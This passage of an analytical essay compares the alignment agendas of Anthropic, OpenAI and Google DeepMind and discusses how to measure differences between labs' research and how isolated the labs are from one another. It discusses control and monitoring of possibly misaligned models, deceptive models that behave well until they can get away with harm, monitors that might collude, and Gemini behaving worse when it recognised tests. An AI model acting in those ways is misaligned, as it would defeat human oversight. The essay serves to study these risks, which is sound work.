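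They then plan for all of this having failed. They borrow an approach from computer security and treat the model like an employee who might be working against the company. It gets access only to what it needs, and other systems log and monitor what it does. Monitors that need little compute check everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable monitors.

The two defences multiply, but only under the right conditions:

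P(harm) = P(the model attempts harm) × P(the monitor misses it, given an attempt)

Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 1% of long tasks, and the monitor misses 5% of ordinary harmful actions. If the monitor is equally good at catching deliberate attempts, harm gets through in 0.05% of tasks, or 1 in 2,000. But a model trying to cause harm will choose moments when it expects to succeed, and a misaligned monitor might let the harm through. If the monitor misses half of the deliberate attempts, harm gets through in 1 in 200 tasks, ten times as often.

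Shah and colleagues propose measuring this with control evaluations, in which testers train or instruct a model to cause harm and see how often it succeeds. Anthropic's January 2025 recommendations contain the same warning, that a monitor's failures may be concentrated in the cases where a model behaves maliciously.

The approach also depends on assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. They regard longer-term research, such as work on formal mathematical methods, as worthwhile but leave it out of the main plan. They also assume that steady increases in computing power and research effort won't produce large, sudden jumps in AI's general abilities. Tests on each generation of models should then reveal mistakes in the plan before they become dangerous.

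Anthropic's pessimistic scenario is hard to reconcile with that last step. Models' abilities could grow smoothly while the evidence about their safety stayed misleading, because the models behaved well until they were capable enough to get away with behaving badly. Shah and colleagues discuss such deception and want teams of testers to attack the plan's assumptions. But they postpone addressing the new risks that superintelligence might bring, whereas Anthropic in 2023 wanted to learn from its research whether safe superintelligence is possible.

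The July 2026 summary from Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team describes a large change of direction. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might work for superintelligence, and avoided Gemini's current problems because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. In a newer area called Deep Alignment, the team now looks for projects whose results should carry over to future systems, and works with the Gemini teams to put them into production.

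Shah and Farquhar give three reasons:

- Current models are probably similar to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress on aligning them should carry over.
- Choices made now may affect later models, as they have with how readable models' reasoning is.
- If progress is very fast, near-future versions of Gemini may do the AI research themselves, and it will be important that those particular models are aligned.

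The change is a little less abrupt than it sounds, because the 2025 paper already favoured methods for existing training. It still brings Google DeepMind closer to Anthropic, which had argued since 2023 that safety researchers must study the most advanced models. This doesn't show that Anthropic's results changed anyone's mind. Shah and Farquhar's reasons are mostly about the progress of AI, which both labs can observe for themselves, so the two labs may have reached similar views independently.

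The team's other areas include amplified oversight, monitoring, interpretability and the theory of agents. Its interpretability researchers have moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate parts. Work on assessing severe risks started largely within the team but has spread across many groups at Google. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a council led by the co-founder Shane Legg makes recommendations on safety.

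### Where the agendas really differ

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider their agenda most similar to Anthropic's, but with much more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. They describe OpenAI as focused on automating alignment research, which they themselves see as a way to speed up the work rather than its main purpose.

However, they were comparing a new document with old ones, which made the contrast look larger than it was. Their source for Anthropic was the 2023 essay, and their source for OpenAI was a 2022 plan whose lead author, Jan Leike, has since moved to Anthropic. By April 2025, Anthropic had published recommendations on monitoring and an account of how it monitored models that operate computers.

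The point about OpenAI has held up better, since Pachocki still puts an automated researcher first. But the other two labs have also moved towards automation. Arb Research lists automated alignment research among the work of Google DeepMind's safety teams. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explores whether language models could help to align themselves, and reports that the company's AI agents outperformed human researchers on a problem in weak-to-strong generalization. Anthropic has also used such agents to work on ten alignment failures, and thinks that automating this part of training could soon be practical. It did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks, and Pachocki says methods that build on what a model learned from text are weak in this respect.

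Google DeepMind's researchers knew their rivals' published arguments and still chose a different emphasis, so ignorance of those arguments can't explain the difference. Private results might explain it. Pachocki writes that he expects rapid progress to continue into recursive self-improvement "based on internal results". If those results are a large part of why OpenAI makes automation so central, another lab that saw them might do the same.

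The clearest substantive difference is over what a model should be aligned to. Anthropic has written a detailed description of Claude's character and given reasons that it hopes Claude will agree with. Pachocki also wants models to have good values of their own, and to keep them whether or not they think anyone is watching. He says much less about how models should weigh those values against human oversight. Shah and colleagues mostly leave the choice of values open. They want methods that can align a model to any target, partly so that governments could set requirements for it.

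Even this difference may be shrinking, since the labs clearly borrow from each other's public methods. Google DeepMind's Deep Alignment researchers now train models on artificial documents to instil positive principles, and Anthropic's researchers had earlier studied the same kind of training as a way to change a model's beliefs. Pachocki mentions the persona selection model, a theory Anthropic published in February 2026, as an example of an approach that OpenAI's work draws on. Google DeepMind also built Gram, a tool for automated audits, on Anthropic's Petri.

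Several other apparent differences are only of vocabulary:

- Anthropic's "scalable oversight" and Google DeepMind's "amplified oversight" are largely the same work.
- Pachocki treats a "spec" and a "constitution" as two names for the written standard by which an AI scores another model's behaviour, and Anthropic's researchers use "model spec" as a general term as well.
- Anthropic's three grounds for trusting a model correspond closely to Google DeepMind's categories of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues divide the argument that a model is aligned into two, depending on whether the evidence comes from how people trained it or from understanding how it works.

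Labs also use the same term for different things. In Anthropic's 2023 essay, "alignment science" means checking whether training has worked, while OpenAI's Alignment Science team spends much of its time on the training itself. Definitions also vary within Google DeepMind. Dragan and colleagues define misalignment as pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions, but in the paper they were announcing, a system is misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm.

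### Stated aims and actual effort

A lab's stated agenda is not evidence of where its effort goes. Anthropic says that its 2025 recommendations are not a list of what its team is working on, and that it lacks the capacity to pursue many of them. The list may even be closer to the opposite of Anthropic's own research, since it describes work the company hoped others would do. By publishing the goals in its roadmap, Anthropic hopes to push its own departments to meet them, though it removes some details from the public version.

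An agenda may also describe only a small part of a company. Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of the large labs it compared. Leaders may not control what those teams do, either. The same review quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he rarely gets to decide what anyone works on, because researchers choose for themselves. Pachocki, however, says OpenAI has concentrated its research on a few directions since about 2017. If Altman is right, research that looks from outside like a bet by leadership could be the result of many researchers' separate choices.

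The table compares the positions that the labs have published, which may differ from how they divide their staff and computing power.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared premises** | | | |
| Training may leave faults | Audit models and correct what the audits find | Stack several safeguards | Add monitoring and security in case the model is misaligned |
| Good behaviour may not carry over to new situations | Explain the reasons behind rules | Treat this as the fundamental challenge of alignment | Extend training to cases where the model fails |
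| AI will do much of the research | Plausible as early as 2027 | Expected if progress continues | Plausible, with feedback that speeds up progress |
| **Differences of emphasis** | | | |
| Automated research | One line of work among several | A central aim of the company | A way to speed up safety work |
| Main way of catching misalignment | Audits, practised on deliberately faulty models | Monitoring of written reasoning | Monitoring combined with computer security |
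| **Differences of substance** | | | |
| What to align a model to | A described character, with oversight ranked first for now | Users' intentions, and in the long run good values | A target that developers or regulators can choose |
| If alignment may be impossible | Find out, and warn the world | Limit scaling to what confidence in safety allows | Rely on gradual progress to expose mistakes, and leave superintelligence for later |

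## How can differences between research agendas be measured?

A lab's papers are a better guide to its work than its strategy documents, because each paper took weeks or months to produce. Several groups have therefore tried to compare the labs by counting their papers and sorting them by subject.

### Counting papers

Delaney and colleagues sorted the three labs' papers from January 2022 to July 2024 by topic, putting each in the category that fit it best. To find papers, they read through the labs' websites and searched a large preprint server for titles containing certain keywords. They included a paper if it was relevant to developing AI safely and either appeared on a lab's own website or had a first author who worked at one of the labs.

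Their count has two versions. The first contains 61 papers, 34% of them on enhancing human feedback and 28% on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a model. The corrected version contains 80 papers, and the two shares are 39% and 24%. The correction moved the largest categories by four or five percentage points, so small gaps between categories don't mean much.

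Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the 17 papers on interpretability, and suggest that this research may owe more to Anthropic's values and history than to commercial incentives. The corrected version of their paper lists 19 interpretability papers, but its sentence about Anthropic still gives the total as 17, a figure presumably left over from the first version. Anthropic's share is between 63% and 74%, depending on how many of the two extra papers it wrote.

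These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling models that might be misaligned, work that has since become one of Google DeepMind's two lines of defence. They found hardly any on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make faulty to study the fault. They expected most companies to avoid the subject but thought Anthropic might continue with it, as it has with the 56 models in AuditBench.

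Their search also found no papers on multi-agent safety, the study of risks from AI systems interacting with each other, although DeepMind stood out for having a whole team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. The search missed DeepMind's relevant papers because some had a first author from elsewhere, some were not on its website, and some had titles without the right keywords. Anyone relying on the count would conclude that all three labs ignored the subject.

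In the forum discussion *IAPS mapping technical safety research at AI companies*, Arthur Conmy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that the report's count of papers missed about half of his lab's interpretability work. The count included Anthropic's informal interpretability updates, because Anthropic called them papers on its website, but left out Google DeepMind blog posts of a similar standard. One of the report's authors replied that they preferred to accept each company's own view of what counts as a paper.

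These omissions could change the results a lot. In the first version, 12 of the 17 interpretability papers, or 71%, were Anthropic's. If the other five all came from Google DeepMind and the search missed five more of its papers, Anthropic's share would be 12 of 22, or 55%.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* uses a much larger sample of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Each institution gets credit in proportion to its share of a paper's authors. If a university student leads a paper with nine co-authors from Google DeepMind, the lab gets credit for 0.9 of a paper. Under Delaney and colleagues' rules, the lab would get no credit unless the paper was on its website.

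The universities provide a useful baseline. If the three labs differ about as much as MIT and Stanford do, their differences may need no special explanation. But the eight categories are too broad for comparing alignment agendas. One of them, "alignment", covers both ways of making models behave as people intend and research on deception and power-seeking, so a lab that worked only on debate could look identical to one that worked only on weak-to-strong generalization.

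Arb Research's 2025 review has separate entries for those two approaches, among dozens of others, and allows a paper to appear under more than one. However, it covers only a selection of each lab's output, so it can't show how a lab divides its effort.

| Count | Coverage | Best used to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | The three labs, in 11 categories | Misses papers that outsiders led or whose titles lack the keywords |
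| *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* | 1,178 papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Companies with universities, and one year with another | Puts most alignment methods in one category |
| Arb Research | Selected work, November 2024 to November 2025 | Which labs take part in a particular line of research | Selects examples, so shares mean little |

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share of each lab's research that is about safety, using a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by title. It found that Anthropic's safety share had fallen and OpenAI's had risen. But a reader pointed out that the count left out a separate alignment blog, the only place where much of Anthropic's safety work appears. Finke also acknowledged that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry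 in an index of papers, and that OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for blog posts than Anthropic does.

### Turning counts into a single number

Dividing the number of papers in each category by the lab's total gives its research portfolio. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a portfolio covers the categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of papers in category i, and an empty category adds nothing. The entropy is 0 bits for a lab whose papers all fall in one category and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for a lab that divides its papers equally between three.

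Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally popular categories that would have the same entropy. The 61 papers in Delaney and colleagues' first version fall into eight categories and have an entropy of 2.42 bits, so they are about as varied as papers divided equally among five categories. Experimenters can apply the same measure to the ideas of AI research agents.

Entropy can't show whether two labs have different priorities. A lab with 60% of its papers on interpretability and 20% each on oversight and monitoring has the same entropy as a lab with 60% on monitoring and 20% on each of the others. Comparing them requires a second measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

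JSD = H(average portfolio) − average of the labs' own entropies

If all the labs have the same portfolio, the average portfolio is the same, and the result is 0. If the labs have different favourites, the average is more even than any single lab's portfolio and has a higher entropy.

Take three invented labs, each of which prefers a different subject:

| | Interpretability | Oversight | Monitoring |
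|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lab B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Lab C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

1. Each lab's entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.37 bits.
2. The average portfolio is perfectly even, so its entropy is about 1.58 bits.
3. The divergence is 1.58 − 1.37, or about 0.21 bits.

The maximum divergence for three labs is also 1.58 bits, reached when no two of them work on the same subject. A divergence of 0.21 bits looks small by comparison, even though each lab writes three times as many papers on its favourite subject as on either of the others. The low number therefore doesn't mean that the labs are much the same.

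The divergence measures how well you can infer which lab wrote a paper from the paper's subject. If someone picks one of the three labs at random and then one of its papers, you have a one-in-three chance of guessing the lab. If you then learn that the paper is about interpretability, the chance that it came from Lab A rises to 60%. At the maximum divergence, you could always identify the lab from the subject.

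The calculation above gives every lab equal weight. Weighting labs by number of papers would also be reasonable, but the average portfolio would then mostly reflect the lab that publishes most.

### How much difference comes from chance?

Jensen–Shannon divergence is almost never exactly zero, even when the labs follow the same policy. The random shuffling of papers described earlier gives a baseline, provided it keeps the number of papers from each lab and in each category the same.

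Whether a divergence of 0.21 bits could easily arise by chance depends on the number of papers. Suppose each invented lab has published 25 papers, with 15 on its main subject and 5 on each of the others. Shuffling the papers among the labs would give an average divergence of about 0.04 bits, and fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would reach 0.21. If each lab has published only five papers, divided three, one and one, the measured divergence is still 0.21 bits, but the average for the shuffled papers is 0.25. The labs then look slightly less different than they would on average by chance.

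A rough formula for the average divergence that chance produces, with labs weighted by their number of papers, is

(labs − 1) × (categories − 1) / (2 × papers × ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. Delaney and colleagues' corrected count has 80 papers in nine categories that contain any papers. Three labs with the same policy would show a divergence of roughly 2 × 8 / (2 × 80 × 0.69), or 0.14 bits. That is two thirds of the divergence between the invented labs, from a policy with no differences in it. The formula becomes unreliable when many categories contain only one or two papers, as they do here, so shuffling the actual papers would be safer.

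The same method can test whether Anthropic specialised in interpretability. The answer depends on how many papers it published on other topics. If Anthropic wrote 20 of the 61 papers in the first version, then 60% of its papers were about interpretability, compared with 12% for the other two labs combined. Assigning the papers to labs at random would give Anthropic at least 12 of the 17 interpretability papers only about once in 5,000 attempts. If it wrote 30 of the 61, the shares would be 40% and 16%, and random assignment would give it at least 12 about once in 28 attempts.

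Both chances are below the usual threshold of one in twenty, but neither calculation is quite fair. Anthropic's interpretability papers were singled out only after the counts were known, and with eight categories and three labs, some combination is likely to stand out. One team may also have written several of the papers as part of one project. Shuffling whole projects instead of single papers would fix this second problem, but someone would have to decide where each project begins and ends.

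If one lab published most of its papers in 2022 and another in 2024, the labs might look different only because the whole field had moved on. Shuffling papers within each year removes this effect.

### Choosing the categories

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) divides mechanistic interpretability into at least ten topics. They include circuit analysis, which traces how parts of a model work together, and automated interpretability, which uses AI to do some of the explaining. The counts for the ten topics add up to 526, and Delaney and colleagues would put all ten in one category.

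Broad categories can hide differences between labs. If two labs each put half of their effort into interpretability and half into oversight, their divergence is 0. But if one lab's interpretability researchers use only sparse autoencoders and the other's study only circuits, giving each method its own category raises the divergence to 0.5 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two labs.

Narrow categories can also make similar agendas look different. Sorting papers by their terminology would put "scalable oversight" and "amplified oversight" in separate categories. If one lab worked only on the first and another only on the second, they would appear to have nothing in common.

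Splitting a category never reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence and usually increases it, so a researcher who hopes to find a difference can easily produce one by splitting categories. The comparison with shuffled papers helps, because the divergence due to chance also rises with the number of categories. But it can't detect a category that merely reflects a lab's vocabulary, because vocabulary really does differ between labs.

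How finely to divide the field depends on the question. The forum post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of such papers, and one reader wanted adversarial robustness split by type of jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). That would help someone comparing security teams. The useful categories for finding out whether secrecy keeps labs on different paths are probably those a research director chooses between, such as interpretability or debate, and perhaps one level below that. It would be sensible to fix the categories before looking at which lab wrote each paper, and then to repeat the analysis with a second set of categories.

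### Measures that don't depend on categories

Software can group papers by their abstracts. A language model turns each abstract into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. A reader of *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suggested clustering the papers this way and asking a language model to summarise each cluster.

Having software guess which lab wrote an abstract avoids arguments about how to label papers, but the software can pick up irrelevant differences in wording. For example, papers from Anthropic tend to mention Claude and papers from Google DeepMind tend to mention Gemini. A better test would remove product names, replace each lab's preferred terms with common ones and measure how often the software still guessed correctly. With equal numbers of papers from the three labs, random guesses would be right a third of the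 time. A success rate of 70% would suggest a real difference, though it might be in writing style.

Overlap between reference lists is some evidence of shared assumptions. If two papers each cite 40 works and have 10 in common, they cite 70 different works between them, an overlap of 14%. Two labs could follow the same literature and still choose different projects, in which case their reference lists would overlap more than their portfolios. Different bets by the labs' leaders would explain this pattern better than isolation would, because the researchers had evidently read the same things.

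A lab's citation count is much less useful for comparing agendas, because it measures influence. It can also depend heavily on a single paper. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* lists 17,709 citations for OpenAI's research on generative AI, but that total appears to leave out a paper on training language models to follow instructions, which alone has about 13,000.

Co-authorship measures contact between labs, so it belongs with the evidence on isolation. Using it to measure differences in research as well would make labs that rarely worked together count as different by definition.

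None of these measures accounts for the quality of the research. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* describes a plan to have safety researchers score every paper, so that the labs' output could be compared after adjusting for quality. The plan was dropped because scorers would be hard to find. According to the list, a smaller lab also deserves more credit for the same output, but the size of a lab is too hard to measure.

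Staff time and computing power would be the most direct measures of a lab's priorities, but they could rank those priorities differently. A lab might have 30 people on interpretability and 10 on oversight, while the oversight team used 80% of their combined computing power because it had to train large models and the interpretability team only had to inspect them. Staff time is probably the better guide to what ideas the lab will have, and computing power to which ideas it considers worth a large experiment.

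Outsiders can rarely get either figure. Even for the whole field, Arb Research could only estimate that between 10 and 100 people worked on chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Comparing the finished models

If the labs approach alignment differently, their models might behave differently. In October 2025, Anthropic published a test in which researchers generated more than 300,000 questions that each set two values against each other. For example, someone who has just lost their job might ask for an honest opinion of a poem they wrote, which sets frankness against kindness. The researchers put the questions to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and found that the models had distinct patterns of priorities. They also found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the written specifications for how models should behave.

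The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on what the labs publish about their research. Anyone with access to the models can run it, and it has enough questions that chance is a minor problem. But it needs a baseline, because two Claude models might disagree with each other on some questions. Only disagreement beyond that level would show a difference between the companies.

Differences in how labs' models behave are weak evidence of differences in their research. Two labs could use the same training method with different specifications, one favouring frankness and the other tact, and get models that often disagree because of a product decision. Labs with very different research could also produce models that answer alike, if the models learned from similar text or were trained to satisfy similar customers. And much alignment research doesn't aim to change a model's answers. An interpretability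 team may spend years learning to detect deception without affecting how the model responds to ordinary questions.

Comparing models is most informative about what each lab chooses to align its models to, which is where the labs' published positions differ most clearly. If the models' priorities moved closer together over several generations, that would be some evidence that the labs were making similar choices, regardless of what they published. It wouldn't show whether they were using similar methods.

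### Measuring research that nobody has published

Confidentiality, the supposed cause of the labs' differences, also distorts every measure of them that relies on papers. The published share of a category depends on both the amount of work and the proportion that the lab releases:

published share = (true share × publication rate) / (sum of the same product over all categories)

Suppose two labs each divide their work equally between interpretability and resisting attacks. Lab A publishes everything. Lab B publishes 80% of its interpretability research but only 20% of its research on attacks, since attackers could use the rest. Lab B's public portfolio is then 80% interpretability and 20% attacks. The labs appear to have a divergence of 0.07 bits, although they divide their research in the same way.

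Selective publication can also hide differences. If one lab splits its effort equally between interpretability and debate, and another splits its effort equally between interpretability and resisting attacks, their true divergence is 0.5 bits. If both publish only their interpretability work, their measured divergence is zero. Secrecy could therefore correlate positively or negatively with measured divergence, whatever its effect on the research itself.

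The size of a lab's safety effort is just as hard to judge. Another reader of Finke pointed out that the labs publish little of their research on improving language models, while Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of other science. A lab can look more committed to safety because it publishes less of its other work. If a lab with 20 safety projects and 80 others publishes everything, safety makes up 20% of its published projects. If it publishes all the safety work but only 20 of the others, that share rises to 50%.

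Timing can help distinguish a change in a lab's research from a change in what it publishes. If a lab tightens its publication rules, its published portfolio can change within months because some papers are withheld. Its research should change more slowly, as existing projects finish and new ones begin. A sudden shift in publications right after a policy change is therefore probably due to withheld papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* reports that publications on generative AI fell at several institutions between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind, so comparisons that span those years should take timing into account.

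It's also possible to work out how much hidden research it would take to overturn a result. If a lab keeps a fraction *u* of its work private and a category makes up a share *s* of what it publishes, the category's true share lies between

(1 − u) × s and (1 − u) × s + u

If a lab keeps some research private, the share of its work in a given category can only be estimated as a range. The lower limit assumes that none of the private work is in that category, and the upper limit assumes that all of it is. Suppose interpretability makes up 60% of one lab's published work and 20% of another's. If each keeps a quarter of its work private, the true shares are 45–70% and 15–40%, so the first lab must do proportionally more interpretability. If each keeps a third private, the ranges are 40–73% and 13–47%, and the second lab could do proportionally more. The ranges start to overlap when each lab keeps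 about 29% of its work private.

That standard is fairly demanding. For amplified oversight at Google DeepMind, the unpublished debate experiments alone bring the hidden fraction above half. The limits are deliberately pessimistic because they allow for the possibility that two labs hide exactly opposite things. Even a rough idea of what each lab tends to withhold would narrow the limits considerably.

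Staff surveys could measure differences between the labs' research agendas. An independent organisation might ask alignment researchers at each lab how they divided their time over the past year, using the same categories for everyone, and publish only the totals. This would cover unpublished work without revealing any results. The survey could also ask researchers what they think the other two labs are working on. Comparing those guesses with the other labs' answers would directly measure how isolated the labs are from one another, which a count of papers can't do.

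Employees who are surveyed may have signed confidentiality agreements that cover even the subject of their work, and published totals for a team of four might identify individuals. Those who reply may also be unrepresentative. If interpretability researchers made up 30% of the people surveyed at a lab and were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 46% of the replies. A lab could avoid this bias by supplying the figures from its own records, but outsiders would then have to trust it to classify its projects honestly.

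Delayed disclosure would give better evidence, but only after a long wait. Each lab could keep a dated register of its alignment projects, including those it abandoned, and release it after perhaps three years, when most of the commercial value was gone. The start dates would show whether two labs began similar work independently or one followed the other's publication. The abandoned projects matter because the models of scientific communities depend on when groups give up on ideas, and people rarely write papers about the ones they drop.

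With a register, researchers could also correct newer counts of papers. If it showed that a lab had published 80% of its interpretability projects and 20% of its projects on resisting attacks, then eight recent papers on interpretability and two on resisting attacks would suggest about ten projects of each kind. The correction would work only if the lab's publication rules had stayed the same since the period the register covers. It would also be very imprecise with only two papers on resisting attacks, since one more would add five projects to the estimate.

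## How isolated are the three labs from one another?

Outsiders can't list everything the three labs keep from one another. But former employees have described some of the rules, the labs have acknowledged some of the gaps, and much of what they share is public.

### Publication rules and unpublished work

In 2025, according to The Next Web, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that the lab had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the lab's researchers, who could not imagine the lab releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published that work in 2017, and most current language models are based on it.

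Six months is a long delay in this field. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in six months. By the time rivals read a delayed paper, it may describe models well behind the ones they are training.

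The rules' effect on alignment research is less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, adds that the rules reportedly made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in products, and alignment researchers spend much of their time looking for weaknesses. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Its alignment team has published at least one awkward finding, that Gemini behaved worse in some tests when it recognised them as tests. Shah and Farquhar explain that Gemini took these for tests of its strategic ability.

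All three labs acknowledge that they have, or have had, unpublished safety work. At Google DeepMind, this includes the alignment team's recent experiments on debate and most of its work on mitigations, which are safeguards against severe risks. The team has published some of the theory behind debate, including a proposed solution to the known problem of a dishonest model splitting an easy question into many hard ones so that its opponent can't tell which contains the flaw. The opponent estimates a probability for each claim, and the dishonest model has to say which estimate is unreasonable. Other labs can read this theory, but not the experiments that would show how well debate works in practice.

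OpenAI had no suitable outlet for shorter, less formal research until it opened its alignment blog in late 2025. According to *Announcing*, most OpenAI researchers don't use LessWrong, the forum where Google DeepMind's alignment researchers post much of their informal work.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic's Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with tests for misalignment. They write that companies like theirs do a significant fraction of this work internally and publish it late or not at all, which creates blind spots.

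An informal blog makes it easier to publish a short experiment that nobody thought worth a full paper, but it doesn't make a company more likely to publish a safeguard that it keeps secret so attackers can't study it.

### Contracts and competition law

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, though contracts can limit how soon they start and what they may share. Almost all noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts enforce these agreements if the restrictions are reasonable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes clauses that keep staff, including people who worked on Gemini, from joining rivals for months. Some senior researchers face a year of paid leave, which one former employee described as a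 very long time in AI.

These clauses make it slower to leave DeepMind in London than to move between the two Californian labs, but they don't stop people from leaving. Nolan reports that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% went to OpenAI.

Confidentiality agreements usually continue after a job ends, and California enforces them. A former employee is not allowed to hand over code or results, but she still remembers them. If she spent a year on a training method that failed, she is unlikely to suggest it to her new colleagues, even if she never tells them the details.

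American competition law restricts what the labs can agree to do together. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts ordinarily condemn a deal between competitors to limit output, whatever the reasons for it. Felstead argues that a joint pause in AI development could count as such a deal. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and penalties for breaking them, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

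According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, companies can probably share a model weakness, an incident report or a defensive technique if they keep the exchange narrow, but they come closer to breaking antitrust law if they discuss release dates, spending on training or the pace of development.

In 2026, companies had little official guidance on how far competitors could legally collaborate. US agencies had withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 on the subject and were asking whether to issue new ones, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In April, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division warned AI companies about "information-sharing and collaboration", Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported.

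In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and he suggested a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI saw no need to wait for a waiver, and its policy chief said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*).

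Later that week, four subscribers to AI services sued the three companies and SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly agreed with Amodei (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Current and former antitrust officials doubt that safety work needs an exemption, but Mondaq points out that their opinions don't stop private parties from suing.

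Competition law doesn't adequately explain why some alignment results go unpublished. A lab can publish a paper without agreeing anything with its rivals, and Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, before anyone had a waiver from competition law. The law probably has more effect on private discussions of plans. Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the risk of scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The labs' lawyers might well object if the labs tried to preserve variety by agreeing that one would study debate and another interpretability.

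### What the labs give away

The labs share a lot in papers and informal posts, and they also share some software. Petri, for example, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Google DeepMind's researchers turned it into Gram. They narrowed it to testing whether a model will commit sabotage, made the test situations more realistic and added a way to look for the cause of bad behaviour.

However, Shah and Farquhar say it is unclear whether automated audits matter for preventing an existential catastrophe. Google DeepMind's team has adopted Anthropic's tool but is less sure than Anthropic that this kind of work is important. Both labs know the tool well, so this looks more like a difference in judgement than a result of isolation.

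Google DeepMind releases Gemma, a family of models that anyone can download, along with tools for studying how they work. The latest tools, Gemma Scope 2, cover Gemma 3. Researchers at another lab can repeat an interpretability experiment on Gemma but not on Claude, because only Anthropic can inspect Claude's internal activity. Anthropic's fellows have released software that traces some of the steps a model takes towards an answer, and it supports a range of models.

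More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. Anthropic pays fellows to work on a research question for four months and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. Its researchers propose the projects, which are meant to produce a public result, and over 65% of fellows have published their work. More than 35% of past fellows joined Anthropic, and many others went into safety research elsewhere. The programme spreads Anthropic's methods and its views on which questions are worth studying.

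OpenAI has paid for research that it doesn't direct. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The grant is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million, and OpenAI has no say in which projects receive the money. OpenAI wants some "uncorrelated work" to exist in case today's main methods stop working, and it hopes to find this in fields such as game theory and cryptography. So at least one of the three labs does not rely on competition between companies to produce enough variety in alignment research.

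Outside researchers and institutions create indirect links between the labs. Google DeepMind's alignment team spreads its ideas by advising outside researchers, and did so on more than 70 pieces of work in two years. It has also worked with the UK AI Security Institute, which distributes OpenAI's grant, to study how to monitor AI agents. A student might write a paper with an adviser from Google DeepMind and then take a fellowship at Anthropic, bringing along opinions that no one at either company has published.

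Independent evaluators could become a stronger link between the labs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that Anthropic has begun to give some of them access similar to an employee's, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* says that OpenAI plans to do the same. An evaluator with access to several labs would know more about their differences than any of their own staff. Confidentiality rules would presumably keep the details private, but the evaluator's general advice to one lab could still reflect what had failed at another.

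### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them on the same day in August.

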